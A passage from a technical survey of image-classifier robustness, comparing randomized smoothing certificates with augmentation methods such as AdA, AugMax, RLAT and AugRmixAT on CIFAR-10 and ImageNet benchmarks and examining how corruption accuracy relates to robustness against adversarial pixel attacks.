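There is one setting in which accuracy in Gaussian noise does give firm protection. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use a network f to build a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many noisy copies, runs each through f, and returns the most frequent answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than

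$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of g. With only two classes, this becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since p_A is 1 − μ, that equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the half-space distance once again. What was an estimate for a bare network is now a guarantee.

The proof bounds the harm an attacker could do, assuming only that f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies correctly. Shifting the image by δ shifts every copy by δ. The correct share drops most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, in which case it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). For example, if f labels 99% of the copies "lighthouse" at σ = 0.25, it must still label at least 63% of them "lighthouse" after a shift of length 0.5, so the majority label stays the same. The guarantee ends at a shift of about 0.58, where the share could fall to one half.

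Certifying the voting classifier does not protect f when f classifies a single image. For example, f could mislabel every point within a distance of 1 of a clean CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.25, the noisy copies lie about 13.9 from the clean image, so almost none fall in this region and the vote barely changes. The voting classifier would still be certified as correct, even though f misclassifies the clean image.

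Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with Gaussian augmentation because a network trained without heavy noise would classify very noisy images unreliably. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 and reported the noise level that worked best for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
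| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote labels correctly with a guarantee up to the stated radius. Unlike a score from PGD or AutoAttack, it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. For each image, there is a chance of at most 0.1% that sampling error makes the guarantee wrong. At a radius of 0.5, the certified accuracy of 49% is far above the 14.8% that Calian and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50 under PGD, though that network was trained differently.

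Randomized smoothing lowers clean accuracy and requires a great deal of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about four times σ with 100,000 copies. A guarantee at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, which is larger than any classifier in the table can certify. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that enlarged the certified radii by adding adversarial training to the noise. It also describes a series of negative results about the method's limits.

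### AugMix, DeepAugment and SIN

Ford and colleagues did not measure networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or SIN, and the formula doesn't apply directly to these augmentations because it relies on Gaussian noise spreading equally in every direction. For a linear classifier, noise typically changes the score by σ‖w‖₂, so the classifier can only become more accurate in noise by making its weights smaller relative to the clean image's score, which moves the boundary farther from the image.

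A fog overlay or a rotation changes the score by w·c, where c is the change to the image. To be accurate in fog, the classifier only needs to keep w·c small for fog, and the rest of w can stay as it is. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has evenly spread weights, and an augmentation then teaches it to ignore 300 of the 3,072 directions completely. If the clean score is unchanged, the distance to the boundary grows by only about 5%. Doubling that distance would require ignoring three-quarters of all directions. Because corruptions can be very large in the directions they affect, ignoring those 300 directions could add a lot of corruption accuracy and almost no adversarial accuracy.

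AutoAugment, which combines simple edits much as AugMix does, seems to be such a case. It had the highest corruption accuracy of any network in Yin and colleagues' tests, 86.1%, and reached 95% on both fog and contrast. In the PixMix comparison, it also improved corruption accuracy but lowered adversarial accuracy.

For these augmentations, accuracy on the noise corruptions should predict adversarial accuracy better than the overall corruption score does. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Calian and colleagues, DeepAugment had higher accuracy than AugMix both on the noise corruptions and under attack, perhaps because its distorted networks produce fine, irregular changes that act somewhat like noise. But combining the two made the network easier to attack, which accuracy on the noise corruptions did not predict and the half-space formula cannot explain.

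The geometric argument is least informative about SIN. Repainting a photograph changes it greatly, but in a consistent style, and a network can learn to ignore style while still reacting strongly to tiny changes that no painting contains. SIN's gains on corruptions and renditions therefore give no reason to expect robustness to attacks, though the geometry doesn't rule it out.

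## Experiments that add a worst-case search to training

AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet and Gaussian noise leave the choice of alteration to chance. Several research groups have replaced some of that chance with a search for the alteration that raises the classifier's loss most. If C(x) is the set of pictures that an augmentation can make from a photograph x, training with such a search aims at

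$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in C(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

In ordinary adversarial training, C(x) contains every picture within ε of x. With other choices of C(x), the classifier is trained on hard blends or distortions. Whether it also learns to withstand small pixel changes depends on how closely these pictures resemble the ones an attacker would make.

### AdA searches the weights of an image-to-image network

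Calian and colleagues' AdversarialAugment (AdA), like DeepAugment, passes a photograph through an image-to-image network with altered weights. DeepAugment picks the alterations at random from a list of hand-written distortions, while AdA searches for alterations that most increase the classifier's loss at that point in training.

The team used DeepAugment's two networks, EDSR and CAE, and added two more. One fills in missing pixels (U-Net), and the other compresses pictures into a code with a limited set of symbols (VQ-VAE). For each training photograph, AdA takes these steps:

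1. It makes a small random change to the weights in every layer of the image-to-image network.
2. It passes the photograph through this network, gives the result to the classifier, and computes how the classifier's loss depends on each weight change.
3. It moves every weight change a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It shrinks the change in any layer where it has become too large. The limit is 1.5% of the Euclidean length of the layer's original weights, so a layer of length 10 can change by at most 0.15.
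5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for a total of ten rounds on CIFAR-10 or three on ImageNet.
6. It compares the resulting picture with the original, using a standard measure of structural similarity. If they differ too much, it blends some of the original back in.
7. It trains the classifier on the result, with the original label.

Step 2 connects AdA to an ordinary attack. With δ for the weight changes and x′ for the altered picture, the chain rule gives

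$$\nabla_\delta L=\Big(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}L$$

The last factor is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which an attacker uses and the four random augmentations do not. The other factor limits the search to changes that the image-to-image network can produce. EDSR has about 1.4 million weights and preserves fine detail, so the search can still make a wide range of changes.

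The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. AdA uses EDSR in every row where it appears.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 70.6% | 17.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.4% | 92.0% | 62.8% | 23.2% | 2.9% |
| AdA | 93.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 41.1% | 9.3% |
| AdA and DeepAugment | 91.2% | 87.6% | 76.6% | 56.3% | 26.3% |
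| AdA, DeepAugment and AugMix | 94.9% | 92.2% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 18.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 86.1% | 76.4% | 82.3% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.0% | 82.6% | 86.0% | 79.8% | 67.1% |

These figures come from the retrained networks in the later version of the paper, and some differ considerably from those in the earlier version. For example, AugMix alone reached 7.2% at 2/255, up from 1.5%. The ordinary network has unusually low clean accuracy, so the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is a better baseline.

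Adding AdA to that combination raised corruption accuracy by only 0.2 points but more than doubled adversarial accuracy at 2/255, while lowering clean accuracy by half a point. Training on worst-case distorted pictures therefore gives some robustness to small pixel changes, even though AdA never searches over the pixels. Calian and colleagues suggest that changing the early layers of the image-to-image network has much the same effect as changing its input.

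The protection weakens as the perturbation budget grows. At 4/255, the network trained with all three methods scored 13.9%. The ordinary network scored 17.4% at 1/255, so the combination seems to have moved the nearest errors almost four times as far away. If the same ratio held at 8/255, the network trained with all three methods would score about 0.5% there, as the ordinary network did at 2/255. Adversarial training gives much higher scores even at 2/255.

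AdA's search also improves accuracy on corruptions, at least when AdA is used alone. With only the random weight changes from step 1 and no search, corruption accuracy was 71.7%, barely above ordinary training. Two rounds of search raised it to 82.1%, and four to ten rounds gave about 84% to 85%. However, well-chosen random distortions can do better without a search. DeepAugment alone reached 88.1% on corruptions, but only 23.6% under attack at 2/255.

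The results with CAE show a clearer difference between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. CAE removes fine detail, which badly damages small images, and training against it lowered clean accuracy to 75.2%. Corruption accuracy was 70.9%, about the same as with ordinary training, but adversarial accuracy at 2/255 rose from 0.5% to 40.9%.

The ImageNet tests used the same PGD attack and reduced training images as the team's comparisons without AdA.

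| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE | Rendition accuracy | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 82.4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| AdA with EDSR | 73.1% | 79.6 | 23.2% | 32.9% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| AdA with EDSR, and DeepAugment | 73.6% | 65.6 | 25.8% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 1.2% |
| AdA with all four networks, DeepAugment and AugMix | 69.3% | 62.9 | 27.8% | 27.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

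The 12.8% accuracy at 1/255 is a real improvement on the 0.7% that DeepAugment reached alone. But at half the usual ImageNet perturbation budget, the best network still misclassified almost 99% of the images. The network with the best mCE and rendition accuracy was clearly not the hardest to attack.

Calian and colleagues also proved that an idealized form of AdA learns to classify corrupted images perfectly as the training set grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the image-to-image network can reproduce every test corruption, and that no permitted setting changes an image's correct label. To test the first assumption, they adjusted the weights of EDSR and CAE to imitate the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Both networks came close for most corruption types, but not for snow and brightness. The theorem covers only images that the image-to-image network can produce, so it gives no guarantee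 against an attacker who can change each pixel freely.

### AugMax searches AugMix's mixing weights

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) makes a smaller change to AugMix. It still chooses the edits in each of the three chains and their strengths at random. It then searches for mixing weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and a share m of the original photograph that raise the classifier's loss.

The search starts from random values. To keep the three weights positive and make them add up to 1, the method writes them as

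$$w_i=\frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}e^{p_j}}$$

and adjusts the unrestricted numbers p₁, p₂ and p₃. At each step it moves these numbers and m by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, and returns m to the range from 0 to 1 if necessary. It takes at most five steps on ImageNet and ten on the smaller datasets, and stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. AugMax thus looks for a blend that is hard enough to cause an error, which need not be the worst one. Training uses both the original and this blend, with a consistency loss that also includes an ordinary AugMix copy.

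This search can change an image in far fewer ways than AdA's. In the earlier lighthouse example, one pixel had a value of 0.80 in the original and 0.40, 0.75 and 0.20 in the three chains. AugMax can give that pixel any value between 0.20 and 0.80, but the weights it uses to do so also apply to every other pixel. The four weights must add up to 1, so only three can vary independently. An attacker can vary all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so there is little reason to expect AugMax to give much protection against small pixel changes.

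Wang and colleagues tested only one attack, which rotated and shifted each CIFAR-10 picture in ten random ways. They counted a failure if any of the ten versions fooled the network. Accuracy under this attack was 30.3% after ordinary training, 54.3% after AugMix and 63.2% after AugMax. Both methods use rotations and shifts in training, so the gain is weak evidence of robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

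AugMax's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than AugMix's, depending on the network, and reached 92.1% with the largest one. AugMax lowered a ResNet-18's mCE on ImageNet-C from 83.1 to 82.6, but it also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 68.1% to 67.6%.

Part of AugMax's gain over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C comes from a normalization layer that Wang and colleagues added to handle the greater variety of training pictures. The layer rescales the values inside the network separately for original and altered pictures, and it rescales half of the features picture by picture. On a Wide ResNet, AugMix scored 89.0% without the layer and 89.7% with it, while AugMax with the layer scored 90.7%. The search accounts for about one percentage point of the total gain of 1.7.

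A harder search does not always help with corruptions. The team compared several ways of choosing the alterations on CIFAR-100:

| Training, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| Worst of five sets of edit strengths, random mixing | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Worst edit strengths, worst mixing and an added spatial attack | 56.6% | 38.7% |
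| PGD adversarial training | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| PGD adversarial training and AugMix | 61.7% | 51.4% |

Searching for the worst case over everything at once gave worse results than training without augmentation. Wang and colleagues explain that worst-case images tend to resemble one another, so the network sees less variety. A similar problem arose in adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues' worst-case noise method. It reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C when training reused old versions of the noise network and 48.9% when it didn't, compared with 49.4% for plain Gaussian noise.

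AugMax is at least cheap. One pass through ImageNet took 5,264 seconds, compared with 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for PGD adversarial training.

### The best budget for corruptions is a small one

Kireev and colleagues tested whether adversarial training on small pixel changes helps with corruptions, and found that the result depends heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 scored 74.6% after ordinary training, 82.7% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with 8/255, the usual budget for robustness to standard attacks. A developer who tried only the usual budget would have concluded that adversarial training slightly reduces accuracy on corrupted images.

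They found the same pattern with ℓ2 budgets, where the usual value is 0.5:

| ℓ2 training budget | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

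As the budget grows, accuracy on noise rises steeply and then levels off, while accuracy on fog and low contrast falls from the start. Clean accuracy also falls, which eventually lowers accuracy on every corruption. Average accuracy peaks where the gains on noise, blur and compression still outweigh these losses.

This small budget helps even though mild Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.2, more than 20 times the best training budget. The half-space formula from the previous section explains how this can happen. If the nearest error is 0.1 away, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes an error 16% of the time. Moving the boundary to 0.2 cuts the rate to 2.3%. A small gain in distance can therefore bring a large gain in noise accuracy. For the same reason, improving noise accuracy is a poor way to improve adversarial accuracy. Unlike the gain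 in noise accuracy, robustness to attacks extends little beyond the training budget.

Training with small budgets also takes less computation. One-step training works about as well as PGD when the budget is small, so Kireev and colleagues used a single gradient step for all but the two largest ℓ∞ budgets.

The benefit of adversarial training nearly disappeared on larger images. On ImageNet-100, corruption accuracy was 47.5% after ordinary training, 47.7% after adversarial training with the best ℓ∞ budget, and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 budget.

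### RLAT searches the network's internal features

Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how much a corruption disturbs a classifier. At the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, brightness moves an image further than fog does (13.0 against 10.2), although fog causes many more errors. Kireev and colleagues therefore turned to LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two pictures by the features they produce inside a trained network:

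$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_l\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x) is the list of features at layer l, and α_l is that layer's weight. By this measure, the distance from the original image is 0.33 for severe fog and only 0.13 for severe brightness.

Adversarial training could use LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm, but finding the worst picture within a given distance is slow. The set of allowed pictures has a complicated shape, so no simple formula can bring a picture back inside it. An earlier method, perceptual adversarial training, handles this with approximate multi-step searches.

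The team's faster version is called relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). Suppose for simplicity that the distance uses one layer, with features φ(x), and that h is the rest of the network. The original problem asks for a pixel change δ that raises the loss while moving the features by at most ε. RLAT searches for the feature change itself, written v:

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(\phi(x)+v),\,y\big)$$

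This relaxation drops the requirement that some real picture produce the changed features. It still allows every change the original problem allowed, along with others that no picture could cause, so its worst case is at least as bad as the original one.

In practice, RLAT changes the pixels and the features at several later layers at the same time. It computes the gradient of the loss at each, scales it to that layer's budget, adds all the changes in one step, and updates the weights. Training a CIFAR-10 network with RLAT took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training and 9.4 for a fast version of perceptual adversarial training.

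RLAT adds to the gains from random augmentations. On CIFAR-10, it adds less when the baseline is better, but the ImageNet-100 results don't show this pattern. JSD is AugMix's consistency loss.

| Training, ResNet-18 | Corruption accuracy without RLAT | With RLAT | Clean accuracy without RLAT | With RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 74.6% | 84.1% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| DeepAugment, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
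| AugMix, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| AugMix and JSD, CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet-100 | 47.5% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| SIN, ImageNet-100 | 53.7% | 54.3% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| AugMix and JSD, ImageNet-100 | 59.3% | 61.1% | 88.4% | 87.1% |

Repeated runs of RLAT alone on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.2 points, so the one-point gain over AugMix with JSD is probably not due to chance. Simple adversarial training on pixels achieved part of that gain, reaching 89.0% with either norm. On ImageNet-100, RLAT also raised accuracy on renditions from 35.1% to 37.0% for SIN and from 31.5% to 33.2% for AugMix.

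Kireev and colleagues attacked the network trained with RLAT alone, using Auto-PGD with ℓ2 budgets between 0.05 and 0.5, and found it substantially more robust than an ordinary network. They did not report attacks on the networks that combine RLAT with AugMix. Those networks would need to be tested separately, because when Calian and colleagues added AugMix to AdA, adversarial accuracy at 2/255 fell from 41.1% to 35.1%.

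### Why released networks did worse on ImageNet-C

Rusak and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion about adversarial training. They tested other teams' adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 scored ten percentage points below its ordinary counterpart, and so did a ResNet-152 with a defence built into its design (35.0% against 45.0%). An AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes meant to fool a network on many images, did slightly better than its baseline (22.2% against 21.1%).

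Kireev and colleagues reply that such comparisons use released networks without adjusting the perturbation budget used in training. Those networks have budgets suited to the standard attacks, and on CIFAR-10 these budgets are far too large for the best corruption accuracy.

The survey by Gavrikov and Keuper gives a rough idea of how much of the harm the attack budget explains on full ImageNet, since their adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks differed only in the attack. Training against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 put corruption accuracy seven points below the baseline. Reducing the budget to 1/255 removed roughly two-thirds of that loss, leaving accuracy about two points below the baseline. Kireev and colleagues searched over budgets on ImageNet-100 and found a gain of less than one point. The budget thus accounts for much of the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw, but the large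 improvement on CIFAR-10-C does not carry over to ImageNet.

The effect of adversarial training on corruption accuracy also depends on other training choices. With the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it lowered corruption accuracy by 0.8 points in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues and raised it by 5.7 points in those of Calian and colleagues. The 5.7-point gain overstates the benefit because the ordinary network used for comparison was weak. Ford and colleagues also measured a gain of 4.6 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

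### AugRmixAT combines AugMix with pixel attacks

*AugRmixAT* (2022) combines AugMix with PGD at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly the usual one for CIFAR-10. AdA and AugMax instead search over altered pictures, and the adversarial training that helps most with corruptions uses a small budget. AugRmixAT makes an AugMix copy and an adversarial copy of each batch of photographs. It then mixes each picture in the original batch and the two copies with another from the same set, using a randomly chosen technique such as Mixup or CutMix.

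If x, x_aug and x_adv are the three mixed versions of a photograph and f gives the network's class probabilities, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{aug}})\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss with the mixed label. The other two penalize different predictions for the altered versions, much like AugMix's consistency loss. A larger λ₂ puts more weight on resisting attacks.

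The table shows results for a Wide ResNet. Corruption accuracy covers all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Interpolated adversarial training is an earlier method that trains on Mixup blends of both clean and attacked pictures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 77.3% | 56.3% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| AugMix | 96.5% | 91.7% | 53.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
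| PGD adversarial training | 87.1% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 95.3% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| AugRmixAT, λ₂ = 1 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 66.2% | 53.2% |
| AugRmixAT, λ₂ = 32 | 89.1% | 81.8% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 57.5% |

Used alone, AugMix removed almost two-thirds of the errors on corrupted pictures but scored slightly below ordinary training under every attack.

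With λ₂ = 1, AugRmixAT appears to avoid the usual trade-off. It has the best clean and corruption accuracy in the table and still classifies more than half of the attacked images correctly. Raising λ₂ to 32 increases accuracy under 20-step PGD by about four points but lowers clean accuracy by nine and corruption accuracy by almost eleven, so that version looks much more like ordinary adversarial training.

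The attack scores for λ₂ = 1 call for caution because they fell steeply as the attack improved and may well fall further. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped 35 points, from 88.0% under FGSM to 53.2% under 20 steps of PGD, whereas the PGD-trained network lost only eight. The only other attack was PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. None of the attacks used more than 20 steps, and AutoAttack was not included. The steps were also short, at 0.003 each, so ten of them could barely reach the edge of the budget.

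Two results are evidence against simple gradient masking. Attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss left accuracy at 54.3%, nearly the same as with the ordinary loss, and attacks transferred from other networks were much less successful than direct attacks. But PGD can overstate robustness. Wang and Zhang's network, which also had high clean accuracy, lost more than half of its Auto-PGD score when Croce and Hein ran all four parts of AutoAttack. Until someone runs AutoAttack on AugRmixAT, 53.2% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and its apparent gain in robustness without any loss of clean accuracy remains unconfirmed.
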